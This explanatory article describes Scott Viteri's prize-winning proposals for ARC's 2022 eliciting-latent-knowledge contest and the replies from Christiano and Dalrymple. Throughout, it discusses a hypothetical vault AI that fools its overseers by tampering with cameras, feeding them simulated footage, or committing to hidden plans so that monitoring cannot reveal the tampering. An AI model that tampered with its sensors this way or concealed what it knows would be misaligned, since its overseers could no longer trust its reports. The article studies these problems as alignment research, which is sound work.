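# Scott Viteri's proposals for eliciting latent knowledge in ARC's 2022 contest

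## The problem ARC posed and the prize Viteri won

Scott Viteri is a computer scientist who won $10,000 in January 2022 in a contest on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, held the contest to collect proposed solutions to a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI to report what it knows about the world when the people overseeing it can be fooled. Viteri proposed learning a translation from the AI's internal states of knowledge to a human's by requiring that their predictions stay matched.

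At the time, Viteri was a doctoral student at Stanford University under Clark Barrett. According to his CV, he worked there on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that programs behave as specified, from September 2019 until January 2022. He then switched to AI safety because he believed alignment was the most morally significant project he could work on. ARC received his winning entry, *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, in the first half of that January. The entry reflects his earlier training, as it consists largely of typed functions and diagrams of state machines.

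### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem with an imaginary vault. The vault holds a diamond, a camera that films the room, and many devices that can stop a thief. People do not know how to operate these devices well enough to defeat a sophisticated robbery, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a model called the predictor, which takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and learns to predict the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. Humans rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted video that model rates highly.

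But this search selects for plans that produce good footage. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal rates well, but so does one that replaces the diamond with a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. Tampering is interference that makes the sensors show a good outcome whatever is really happening. Once the plans become too complicated for people to follow, they can't tell from the video alone which kind of plan they are looking at.

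Yet if the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has interfered with it, the predictor's internal computation must be tracking the interference. Facts that an AI's computation tracks but its visible output does not show are its latent knowledge.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they are unwilling to rely on them, because a capable enough system might defeat any given set and because it seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They would rather ask the AI, so they add a reporter, a model that learns to answer human questions by reading the predictor's internal state. If an honest reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the overseers can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

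### Two reporters with the same score

To train a reporter, people need questions whose answers they already know. The obvious approach is to start with easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering it attempts is crude enough for a viewer to spot, and humans label what happened. People hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will still do so when a stronger AI makes the plans.

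To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which. It is used to calculate how probable the unseen facts are, given the seen ones. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

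One possible reporter searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts what it finds into the human's categories. This is the direct translator, which gives what the predictor actually knows in human terms. Another possible reporter takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. This is the human simulator. Their answers to "Is the diamond still there?" compare as follows:

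| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake picture | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

Let T(x) and H(x) be the answers that the direct translator and the human simulator give in situation x. On every x in the training set, T(x) = H(x), so both have the same training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The answers differ only outside the training set, which is where the overseers need help. Human mistakes make the problem worse, because if a person mislabels a video, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and has a lower loss than the direct translator.

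Better labels only postpone the difficulty. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then supplies the labels. A reporter that imitates an onlooker will make errors, since the operator knows about tricks the onlooker missed. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts would catch those tricks and still miss tampering that depends on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. However, teaching humans a fact may take far more computation than training a network that exploits it, and ARC wants a method that needs only a little more computation than ordinary training.

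Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. In one of their examples, an AI reads weather reports and must answer a question about sunshine, which the reports do not measure. The developers cannot see the sunshine either, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true can therefore do as well in training as one that gives its own best guess.

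The theorem covers strategies that are indifferent between "robustly capable" agents, meaning agents that act optimally by the training objective however conditions change. It shows that such a strategy can produce a dishonest agent, but not that this is likely. It also does not rule out strategies that look at how an agent computes its answers. ARC had already advised entrants in the contest rules that they would probably need to "open up the black box".

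### What ontology mismatch adds

Looking inside the predictor only helps if people can interpret its internals. An agent's ontology is the set of concepts and states in which it represents the world, and the predictor's may differ so much from the human's that translating between them becomes complex. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch. For example, people might think in terms of solid objects while an AI thinks in terms of atoms, so no single part of its model would represent the diamond. Christiano and colleagues find neat mismatches like this useful as examples but not very likely. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's internal structure does not resemble anything a human would recognize as a concept.

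Penalizing complicated reporters during training favours honesty if the predictor's ontology is close to the human one, because the direct translator then needs only a short dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning. But the dictionary can keep growing as more layers separate the predictor's concepts from the human ones. The size of the human simulator depends only on the human's model, so it stays the same however large the predictor becomes. Past some point the direct translator is the more complicated of the two, and the penalty selects the human simulator.

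Christiano and colleagues admit that their illustration, a predictor working at ever lower levels of physics, is not particularly realistic and that the progression could not continue forever. They add that existing neural networks already seem complex enough inside to make translation difficult. Viteri worked on this translation problem in his proposals, where he tries to define what would make a translation between two ontologies correct, using how each agent's states change over time.

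### The builder and the breaker

ARC studies such proposals on paper, as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, which is a possible world with enough detail about the AI and the humans to reason about what the strategy would produce. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should find in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead. The builder can reply that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

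For a test case to count as a counterexample, the breaker must argue that the AI understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Borderline cases do not count. The breaker does not have to show that the scenario is probable. Nobody at ARC thinks that a real AI will reason purely with a Bayes net, but one could conceivably reason that way about some things, so a strategy that fails in that case is ruled out.

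ARC set such a strict standard because it fears that methods which work on today's systems could fail suddenly on more capable ones, with little time to find replacements. The standard also lets researchers discard ideas without building anything. The drawback, which ARC acknowledges on its website, is that the method can miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic networks. A counterexample to Viteri's proposal therefore shows that the proposal can fail, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

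ARC still presents the 2021 report as the explanation of its broader agenda, but it now works on predicting a network's behaviour by analysing its internal mechanisms. In June 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the part of the agenda meant to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, as with hacked cameras, was "mostly on the back burner".

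### The contest and the $10,000

The contest opened this game to outsiders in January and February 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the features of a hard test case that had defeated earlier strategies. To win, an entrant did not have to solve the problem, but had to specify a strategy that survived every counterexample on the list, so that a breaker would need a new one. The list could grow during the contest, and later entries then had to handle the additions too.

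ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal it thought met the bar, and $50,000 for one it had not considered before if that proposal seemed sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break. Sums in between could go to promising ideas ARC had already considered, to proposals that offered new counterexamples or clarified some aspect of the problem, and to work that was interesting in other ways. ARC had final discretion over the awards. It said a major purpose of the money was to support people who understood the problem well enough to start contributing, whether or not their ideas were new to ARC. It had already given retroactive prizes to four people, including David Dalrymple, for earlier proposals.

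In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people, all received before 14 January, and awarded $70,000. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports eight winners but names only seven. Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. Viteri received one of four $10,000 awards, and two more proposals received $5,000 each.

The deadline for the rest of the contest was 15 February. ARC received 197 proposals in total, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Nobody won $50,000, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, somewhat less than Viteri received.

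Under these rules, Viteri's prize means that ARC thought his proposal handled all the counterexamples listed at the time and had enough additional merit to pay him twice the minimum. The announcement of the winners gives only names and amounts, so it is unclear what that merit was. The final results describe families of proposals that cover about 90% of the submissions and name the people behind the main ones, but Viteri is not among them.

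ARC said that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and it published counterexamples to each of the main prize-winning families, so the prize does not mean that ARC considered Viteri's strategy a solution or even a new idea. Small differences between winners are also hard to interpret, because ARC admitted to "slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest" and to many fuzzy judgment calls. It did not say whether it was more lenient in the first half, which included Viteri's entry, or in the second.

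## First proposals in the December 2021 comments

Viteri first responded to the problem on 15 December 2021, in a comment on the forum LessWrong under the post announcing ARC's report. He began by checking whether he had understood the problem, then sketched a way to recover what the predictor knows. Paul Christiano, one of the report's authors, and David Dalrymple, a researcher who posts as davidad, both replied. Dalrymple built his own proposal on Viteri's comment.

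### Scoring the hidden states

Viteri starts from the fact that a camera loses information. Let s be a state of the world and Camera(s) the image the camera produces in that state. Many states produce the same image, so humans who see only the image have to guess which state produced it. Viteri expects they would in practice pick the one that seemed most probable before they saw the image.

He then assumes a faithful predictor M, which takes an action a and the current image c and returns the next image. Like ARC, he reasons that M can only forecast accurately if it carries information about the hidden state behind c. One could therefore take every state that fits c, work out which image would follow from it, and see how well that image matches M's forecast. He called the function that does this the Recognizer. If Next(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a, each candidate state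 gets a score:

score(s) = M(a, c) · Camera(Next(s, a))

The dot is the inner product, which Viteri uses to measure how similar the two images are. The Recognizer then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(s) = exp(score(s)) / (the sum of exp(score(s′)) over every state s′ that fits c)

A planner can use these probabilities to calculate how good humans would expect the true state to be.

Suppose the camera shows a diamond and only two states are consistent with the image. In the first, the diamond is on its pedestal. In the second, a thief has taken it and put a photograph in front of the lens. The action is to swing the camera to one side. The next image would still show a diamond in the first state, coded as (1, 0), and an empty pedestal in the second, coded as (0, 1). If M predicts the empty pedestal, the two states score 0 and 1, and their probabilities are about 0.27 and 0.73. The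 Recognizer therefore rates theft as more likely, even though the current image shows a diamond.

The formula above is Viteri's corrected version. His first formula used the Euclidean distance between the images, which is larger when they match worse. In this example, that formula would have given the honest state a probability of 1. He replaced it after Christiano asked what the distance symbol meant.

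Two difficulties remain even in this small case. As Viteri wrote it, M receives only an action and one image, so it would have to make the same forecast for both states. Any information about the theft must come from something else, such as the earlier video that ARC's predictor receives. Also, if the action is to wait, both states lead to the same picture of a diamond, and each gets a probability of one half. The Recognizer can only distinguish states that some action would make look different.

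Christiano agreed that intuitively one ought to be able to recover information about the hidden state, but wrote that "it's not clear how to do so". The Recognizer needs a list of the world's true states and the rules by which they change, and nobody can supply these for a real vault. Christiano added that all of ARC's strategies also involve the human's own model of the world, which has its own set of states. The predictor's internal states may differ from both the world's states and those in the human's model.

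### A function from machine states to human states

Viteri wrote that his first solution "falls apart" if human judgement applies to states of human knowledge instead of states of the world. He now looked for a function F that takes a machine state (S_M), the AI's internal knowledge of the world, and returns a human state (S_H), the corresponding human knowledge. People could then judge a machine state by translating it with F and applying their own values to the result.

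He built F in two stages. The first converts a machine state into a camera image by trying many sequences of images and actions, then converts the image into a probability distribution over the world states that fit it. The second draws world states from that distribution, works out what a human eye would see in each, and feeds this to a model of how human knowledge changes with experience. It then averages the results to get the human state.

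Dalrymple replied on 17 December, listing several faults in the proposal. Viteri had composed the two stages in the wrong order, which is easy to fix. He had also averaged human states, but an average of two states of knowledge may not be a state of knowledge. Dalrymple suggested returning a probability distribution over human states and averaging only the final verdicts. More seriously, Viteri's two prediction functions took in observations and returned internal states, so neither made a testable prediction. Dalrymple also recommended feeding in one action at a time, because Viteri's version did not guarantee that a list of actions would have the same effect as its parts applied one after another.

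On 24 December, Christiano asked how anyone would have access to the true states of the world or the true map from those states to video. Viteri had not explained this or said where the sequences of images and actions came from. Christiano also suspected that both stages moved the world forward through arbitrary actions, in which case the machine state and the human state would describe different times.

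Another problem is that the first stage begins by reducing the machine state to a camera image, so two machine states with the same image always get the same translation. F would translate a theft hidden by a perfect fake image as a safe diamond, which is the human simulator's mistake. Viteri returned to F in a later post, *REPL’s and ELK*, and in his contest submission, where he tried to learn F by matching the two agents' predictions.

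### Dalrymple's distance

Dalrymple avoided using the true world states. He assumed that the human and the machine have the same possible actions and observations, and that each has a model which takes its current state and an action and gives probabilities for the next observation and the next state. Any state then determines a forecast of the observations that would follow each possible sequence of actions. The human's and the machine's forecasts can be compared even if their concepts have nothing in common.

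This lets one define a distance between a human state and a machine state. To estimate how good a machine state is, Dalrymple would average the human ratings of nearby human states, giving more weight to the nearer ones. If a machine state is far from every human state, the estimate is unreliable, so the system would raise a warning or lower the state's rating, a step he called crucial.

His first definition built on the Kantorovich distance, a metric between probability distributions that *Correspondences between codensity and coupling-based liftings, a practical approach* (Humeau, Petrisan and Rot, 2024) describes as widely used. Dalrymple thought the result was too strict. If the machine knows more than the human, some sequence of actions will eventually lead to an event that the machine confidently expects and the human considers almost impossible. The two states would then be as far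 apart as possible, even if they agreed about nearly everything else.

His second definition gives less weight to disagreements that take longer to reach:

d(s_H, s_M) = the maximum over actions a of [ D + γ × the expected value of d(s_H′, s_M′) ]

Here D measures how much the two models disagree about the next observation after action a, s_H′ and s_M′ are the states that follow, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. One can think of the distance as the best score an adversary can get by feeding both models the same actions and earning points whenever their predictions differ. Dalrymple left the choice of D open, provided it had an upper limit.

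For example, suppose D ranges from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9. If the adversary can make the models disagree completely from the first step onwards, the distance is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the models agree for the 20 steps the adversary needs to cause that disagreement, the distance is only about 1.2. In the vault with the photograph, an adversary can swing the camera immediately, so the machine state is far from the human state "the diamond is safe".

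### The box that simulates the human's model

Christiano answered with a counterexample in which someone disconnects the camera and the actuators (the parts through which the AI acts) from the vault and connects them to a box. The box simulates the human's model, starting from the state in which all is well, and feeds the model's predictions to the camera. If the adversary swings the camera, the box shows what a human would expect to see from the new angle. The predictions match what the camera shows whatever the adversary does, so the distance is zero and there is no warning. Dalrymple agreed that the distance would be zero.

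Christiano first came across this case in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where Taylor and colleagues (2016) discuss an AI whose goal is to put a sandwich in a room. They describe three states, one with a real sandwich, one with a printed picture of a sandwich, and one in which the AI has plugged its sensors into a virtual world. Moving the camera exposes the picture but not the virtual world. They suggest looking at the moment just before the AI enters the virtual world, when it could still leave and see that there is no sandwich. The predictions from that state are very different from those for the state with the real sandwich. If a method for comparing states could not make sudden jumps, it might therefore treat the virtual world as very different from the real sandwich too.

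Christiano did not think this could work, and the Alignment Research Center later published a counterexample to contest entries based on a similar idea. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, so a tiny change, such as inserting the word "not", would make them describe a very different world. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change sharply too.

One of Dalrymple's replies to the box was that a predictor in this state may have no latent knowledge left to elicit, since it makes exactly the same forecasts as one that believes the diamond is safe. *Is ELK enough?*, a later post that came out of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes how this could happen. If the sensors will only ever show a simulation, the predictor no longer needs to track the real diamond and can reuse the same variable for the simulated one. But it must still recognize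 that it is entering the simulation. Christiano made the same point against Dalrymple, arguing that the AI brought about the tampering and had to reason about it to predict the result.

Dalrymple also argued that the AI would have no incentive to seek out the box, because the diamond is already safe at the start and a state that merely looks safe scores no better. Christiano replied that real tasks get harder while tampering stays about as hard, so tampering eventually becomes the easier way to get a good score. Dalrymple accepted this for tasks whose goal is hard to reach. He had been thinking of the vault, but Christiano expected that task to get harder too, as thieves became more sophisticated.

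A third reply was that an AI blinding itself this way can't see threats that might break the box and reveal the missing diamond. To avoid that risk, it would first have to build a successor AI to guard the box. Christiano agreed that tampering that never gives any sign seems unrealistic and that more realistic tampering should be much easier to catch, but an unlikely case still counts in ARC's game.

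### Whether the path gives the tampering away

Dalrymple was therefore willing to let the final state look safe, as long as the AI had to pass through states that looked bad on the way. An overseer who rejected those earlier states would never reach the box. Christiano accepted this in principle but asked why the earlier states would look bad. If the tampering uses a mechanism that people don't understand, the preparations may look like ordinary steps towards a good outcome.

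Dalrymple's answer relied on the adversary, which he assumed to be as capable as the predictor. For part of the time that the AI is building its successor, someone could still change the successor's goals. With a few different actions, the adversary could make the successor forever show bizarre images that no human state predicts, instead of a convincing vault. As the successor nears completion, the adversary needs fewer actions to do this, so the discounted distance rises and the warning comes before the successor is in control.

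He saw a possible loophole himself. Before starting work, an AI could burn a hash of the successor's goals into a wall, so that nobody could change the goals later. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it is extremely hard to find different data with the same code. Dalrymple suspected such tricks never work, because one could modify the unfinished successor to check a hash on the ceiling instead.

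Christiano's version was harder to counter. His AI first installs a machine between itself and its actuators that blocks any action without the right hash. This commits the AI to its own actions rather than to the successor's goals. He developed the case in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, where the AI commits to its next 50,000 actions and a device cuts power to its motors if it departs from them. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have produced visible tampering, but with the device in place it only stops the AI. The adversary can't turn the secret plan into an obvious one, so the path need not look bad.

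Dalrymple's argument requires every path to undetectable tampering to pass through at least one bad-looking state, so the hash, however contrived, breaks it. Christiano also gave a less contrived case, a chaotic environment in which changing one early action alters which later actions are possible.

The distance might also raise false alarms. Dalrymple conceded that it would penalize harmless situations in which a moderate number of actions could produce observations that make no sense to humans. Christiano feared that every machine state might be close to such observations. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a related failure, in which 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. If N is 1,000, exposing the tampering takes 1,000 steps, whereas an AI in an untouched vault could tamper from scratch in 200. A test based on short routes to suspicious observations would rate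 the untouched vault as more dangerous.

Christiano still thought it very important in practice to look for actions that resemble demonstrable tampering. But the Alignment Research Center added undetectable tampering to its contest's list of counterexamples, including tampering whose early steps cannot be used for anything detectable. Viteri's later submission therefore had to address such tampering.

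### Sharing the credit

ARC gave Dalrymple a retroactive prize of $5,000. Viteri did not receive one. After ARC named the first-round winners, Dalrymple commented that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without reading Viteri's comment, so he had suggested giving Viteri 25% of the money, or $1,250.

He based this share on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could join. If Dalrymple comes first, he has a one-half chance of producing the idea alone, and Viteri adds the other half. If Viteri comes first, he adds nothing, assuming he would not have produced the idea by himself. Viteri's share is the average of one half and zero, which is one quarter. Dalrymple wrote that he believed ARC had reallocated the money as he suggested.

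## The contest submission: matching the AI's predictions to a human's

In his December comments, Viteri tried to build the ontology map F by hand, out of cameras, eyes and world states. In his contest entry, he instead stated a condition that a good F should satisfy and relied on training to find such an F. Suppose the AI makes an observation and F then translates its updated knowledge into human terms. The result should be the same as if F had translated the AI's knowledge first and a human with that knowledge had then made the observation.

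Viteri revised *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK* after Mark Xu, who co-wrote ARC's report, asked for changes by email. The public copy is the revised version, in which Viteri highlighted those changes.

### An agent as four functions

Viteri starts with a set S of world states and a transition function, which takes a world state and an action and returns the next world state. An agent X has its own set of internal states, S_X, and four functions:

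| Function | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor_X | A world state | What X observes |
| Predict_X | X's internal state and an observation | X's new internal state |
| Extract_X | X's internal state | What X expects to observe |
| Act_X | X's internal state | X's action |

At each time step, the human H and the machine M observe the same world state through their own sensors. Each sensor is an "abstraction" because many world states can produce the same observation. H and M then update their internal states and act, and their two actions together move the world to its next state.

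Predict returns a state of knowledge, which only Extract turns into something that can be checked against the sensors. This answers Dalrymple's complaint about untestable predictions. The new setup also largely meets Christiano's objection about the world's true states, because F now takes only machine states as input, and training it requires only simultaneous observations by the two agents.

F has the same purpose as in December. If the human utility function U gives each human state a number for how good it is, the score of a machine state m is U(F(m)).

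### Why F cannot be learned from simultaneous states

Viteri wanted F to translate each of the machine's concepts into the human concept closest in meaning, even if the human in the simulation never has that concept at the same time. He therefore rejected the idea of simulating many histories of the world, recording the machine state and the human state at each moment, and training F to predict the second from the first. This would lose the knowledge that F is meant to recover. Suppose someone has tampered with a camera and only the AI has noticed. The human still trusts the camera, so F would learn to translate "the camera is faulty" as "all is well", behaving like ARC's human simulator.

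### The loss

Viteri therefore trains F so that two routes from a machine state to a human state give the same result. Let m be a machine state, and let o_M and o_H be what the machine and the human observe when the world is in a given state.

- On one route, the machine updates on its observation and F translates the result: h1 = F(Predict_M(m, o_M)).
- On the other, F translates the machine's old state and the human updates on the human observation: h2 = Predict_H(F(m), o_H).

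Training then minimizes

Dist(h1, h2) + λ|U(h1) − U(h2)|

The second route starts from F(m), so it gives the conclusion a human would reach if they started with the AI's knowledge. The simulated human's actual beliefs appear nowhere in the formula. The loss can therefore, in principle, match a machine state to a human state that never occurs alongside it.

Viteri defines Dist, the distance between the two human states, using a graph whose points are the human's states. An arrow runs from one state to another wherever some observation would move the human between them, and Dist is the number of arrows on the shortest path. He does not measure the distance between the lists of numbers a neural network might use to represent states, because those numbers are arbitrary. Multiplying one of them by 1,000 throughout the network, and adjusting the rest to compensate, would change the distances without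 changing any prediction. Viteri also worried that the machine could choose a representation of the human's states that distorted F. The graph requires a finite set of separate states, so he proposed training the machine's prediction function to work with such a set, for example by rounding its inputs and outputs.

Counting arrows may put opposite beliefs only one step apart, since one glance at an empty pedestal can take a person from being sure that the diamond is safe to being sure that it is gone. Arrows also have a direction, and the submission does not explain what to do if no path leads from h1 to h2. In a later post, *REPL's and ELK*, Viteri required only some distance metric on human states.

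The utility term partly corrects the first of these oddities. It adds a penalty, scaled by λ, when the two routes lead to states that people value differently. Suppose the human's states also record whether the vault's light is on. Mistaking light for dark and mistaking a stolen diamond for a safe one might both be errors of one step, but only the second changes the utility. With a larger λ, training trades accuracy about the light for accuracy about the diamond.

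### A vault with two states

The following example does not come from the submission. The human has two states, Safe and Stolen, and the machine has two, s and t. In each state, either agent can receive one of three observations. A "picture" leaves both states unchanged, an "alarm" moves the human to Stolen and the machine to t, and an "all-clear" moves the human to Safe and the machine to s. U is 1 for Safe and 0 for Stolen, and λ is 1.

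Safe and Stolen are one arrow apart in either direction and their utilities differ by 1, so the loss is 2 whenever the two routes disagree and 0 when they agree. If both agents always see the same thing, there are six combinations of machine state and observation. The loss happens to be the same whether the machine starts in s or t:

| Map | Picture | Alarm | All-clear | Average over the six pairs |
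|---|---|---|---|---|
| s to Safe, t to Stolen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both to Safe | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4/6 |
| Both to Stolen | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4/6 |
| s to Stolen, t to Safe | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8/6 |

One possible map, F, sends both machine states to Safe. When the alarm sounds, the machine moves to t, which F translates as Safe. If F instead translates the machine's old state before the alarm, the result is also Safe, but a human in that state who then hears the alarm moves to Stolen. The two routes end in different states, and the loss is 2.

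This example also shows why matching simultaneous states is misleading. If the human in the recorded histories always sleeps through the alarm, the records pair t with Safe, and a map learned from them would send both machine states to Safe. Viteri's loss is 4/6 for that map and 0 for the correct one. However, the loss distinguishes the maps only because it is computed with both agents hearing the alarm, and covert tampering can make their observations differ.

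Only the alarm and the all-clear distinguish the maps in the table, since every map scores 0 on the picture alone. Viteri examined this kind of situation by fixing a single observation and leaving out actions, so that each state leads to exactly one next state. A machine state that leads back to itself must then translate to a human state that does the same, and a loop of machine states must correspond to a loop of human states.

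He conjectured that training would preserve the overall shape of the machine's graph as far as possible, and would tend to merge machine states rather than separate connected ones. For instance, a loop of six machine states fits exactly onto a loop of three human states if F gives each pair of opposite states the same translation, but a loop of three machine states can't fit onto a loop of five human states without separating some connected states. Merging states is harmless if they differ only in details that people have no concept for, but merging Safe with Stolen is dangerous.

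### The second map he dropped

In an earlier version, Viteri used a second map, F′, from human states back to machine states. F translated the machine state m into a human state, the human's prediction function updated that state, and F′ translated the result back. Training compared the resulting machine state with the one the machine reached by itself.

He dropped F′ because the two maps together could memorize machine states and reconstruct them perfectly. For example, F could always return a human state in which the diamond is safe, but encode m in an irrelevant detail, such as the pattern of scratches on the vault door. Learning about the diamond would not change the human's belief about the scratches. F′ could then decode m from the scratches, compute the machine's next state, and get a perfect score even when the human state was wrong about the diamond.

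With F alone, both routes end in human states, so there is no decoder to reward such a code. But the comparison no longer tests whether F has kept the information in m, so maps that merge machine states become a concern. Viteri still asked for a reversible F when he introduced the loss, though he later changed his mind about whether this was necessary.

### Agents as read-eval-print loops

Viteri explained the thinking behind his definition of an agent in *REPL's* (2022), which he posted on LessWrong on 15 February 2022, the last day of the contest. He compares an agent to a read-eval-print loop (REPL), a program that reads a command typed by the user, evaluates it, prints the result, and waits for the next one. Viteri wrote that this framing "all but wrote my ELK proposal for me".

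An agent in this version has three functions. Read is the old Sensor, Eval is Predict, and Print is Act, since an agent's "printout" is its action on the world. Dropping Extract makes the definition neater but removes the function one would use to train Eval against real observations.

scottviteri then points out that the environment has the same form as the agent. If A is the set of things the environment can show the agent and A_X is the set of the agent's actions, then, with a subscript corrected as the commenter martinkunev suggested:

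Environment: Print takes S to A; Eval takes S and A_X to S

Agent: Print takes S_X to A_X; Eval takes S_X and A to S_X

The agent reads what the environment prints, and the environment reads what the agent prints. Viteri calls the two dual and draws their interaction as a game tree, in which each side's printout selects the branch the other follows next. The loss for F does not depend on this duality, but the framing explains why he treats translation as a graph problem. In this framing, the world, the human and the AI are all state machines, and F is a map between two of them.

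Julian Schrittwieser, a commenter, asked how this differed from the standard setup in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to choose actions that earn rewards from its environment. Viteri did not reply, but the post suggests two differences. Its definition includes the agent's internal states, and it has no separate reward. Viteri notes in the post that a reward could be a function of the agent's whole history of actions.

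Another commenter, TLW, objected that the model lets an agent do unlimited computation in each time step, which "seems unphysical". This matters for F too, because a fast AI might draw thousands of conclusions between one camera image and the next, while a human draws one or two. The loss compares their states after each has made a single update, so a human who would reach the same conclusion an hour later counts as disagreeing.

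### Matching concepts by how they change

In *REPL’s and ELK*, Viteri explains why he compares predictions at all. He would like to call a human concept h and a machine concept m equal if every function gives the same output for both. But h and m have different types, so no function accepts both as inputs. He therefore asks how each concept changes when the agents observe the same world:

If Eval_H(h, Read_H(s)) = Eval_M(m, Read_M(s)) for every world state s, then h = m.

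This runs into the same difficulty, because the outputs also belong to different ontologies. Viteri concludes that it still gives a kind of inductive step. Evidence that the later concepts match is evidence that the earlier ones do, and such evidence can pass from pair to pair. He compares this with matching the points of two unlabeled graphs using only the arrows between them. He believes this kind of coherence argument is the best available, because the person building the map isn't allowed to look at what any particular machine or human state means.

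But the inductive step needs a first pair of matched states. In the two-state vault, the shared alarm provides one because it moves the machine to t and the human to Stolen. The arrows alone can't determine a first pair if the two graphs match in more than one alignment. How much Viteri's method can recover therefore depends on how much the shared observations reveal and how irregular the two graphs are.

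### Where the states come from

Readers of *REPL's and ELK* had a more basic worry. One wrote that the proposal avoids some of the hard parts of the problem by assuming we already know how to find "the state according to the AI/human". Another agreed and asked how the second route could work in practice. Someone has to take F(m), a complete state of knowledge, add an observation, and report the resulting state. Nobody can describe a complete state of knowledge to a real person, so this reader thought Viteri would need to train a neural network to imitate a human and accept such states as input.

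The objection has less force on the machine's side. ARC's problem already allows the reporter to read the predictor's internal state, although someone would still have to organize a real network's activity into distinct states that change with each observation. The objection is right about the human side. Viteri's submission treats S_H as the machine's simulation of the human's state and suggests that people's predictions could supervise Predict_H. But people can only say what they expect to see, and many different networks could produce the same expectations using different internal states. The utility function is also defined on these states, so someone would have to work out which of them mean that the diamond is safe, which is a small version of the original problem with the simulated human in place of the predictor.

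This kind of simulated human differs from ARC's human simulator because it starts from the AI's knowledge, as translated by F. Still, anyone who has built the first kind already has most of what they need to build ARC's.

### The Game of Life experiment

The same reader asked for a concrete machine-learning setup. Viteri said a proper reply would take another post, but he briefly described an experiment he was running with the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes by a fixed rule. A cell is alive at the next step if it has three live neighbours, or if it is already alive and has two. Otherwise it is dead.

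In the comment on *REPL’s and ELK*, he sets the experiment up as follows:

1. The grid plays the part of the world, and neither agent can act on it.
2. The "human" sees the grid in 5×5 squares and learns only whether most of the cells in each square are alive. The "AI" sees the same kind of majority vote for 3×3 squares.
3. Each agent learns a prediction function by comparing the observations it predicts with the ones that follow.
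4. Viteri then trains F between the two agents and runs them in lockstep. The experiment succeeds if the AI can use F to suggest better beliefs to the human, as measured by how well the human then predicts its own future observations.

If the squares tile a 15×15 grid, the AI gets 25 votes at each step and the human gets 9. The AI therefore has a finer but still incomplete view. A lone 2×2 block of live cells, which survives unchanged if undisturbed, is too small to form a majority in any of the AI's or the human's squares. The AI also can't always work out what the human sees. If all four of the AI's squares that overlap the human's top-left square vote "alive", the human's square could contain anything from 9 to 25 live cells, and it needs 13 for a majority. Each agent can thus know something the other does not, whereas ARC's problem is about an AI that knows more than the human.

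In the submission, Viteri had planned a slightly different experiment. The sensors might report whether any cell in each 2×2 square was alive (the maximum of the square), and agents could act by flipping cells. He would train the machine for longer to make it more sophisticated, then measure how well machine states could be reconstructed from human states as the gap between the two agents grew. A map that keeps information would score well on this measure, but so would one that hides the information in a code, which is why he dropped F′.

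The later measure is better in this respect, because a code that the human can't use would not improve the human's predictions. But a belief can predict observations well and still be false, as with ARC's perfect fake picture of the diamond. A stricter test would compare the translated beliefs with the actual grid, which the experimenter can see in full, but Viteri did not mention such a test. His setup also had no tampering, so even a success would have shown only that F can transfer useful knowledge between two agents with working sensors.

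### Talks and later work

Viteri does not seem to have published any results from the experiment. On 27 June 2022, he gave a talk called "Computation, communication, and ontology maps" at the Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute in Berkeley. David Spivak, whom he had thanked for help with the REPL idea, works there. According to the abstract on the institute's *Berkeley Seminar* page, Viteri would introduce REPLs as a basis for reasoning about agents, build ontology maps on top of them, and discuss the role of communication. The abstract does not mention an experiment. Viteri's CV lists this talk and another on the trade-offs in designing ontology maps, but no paper on the Game of Life.

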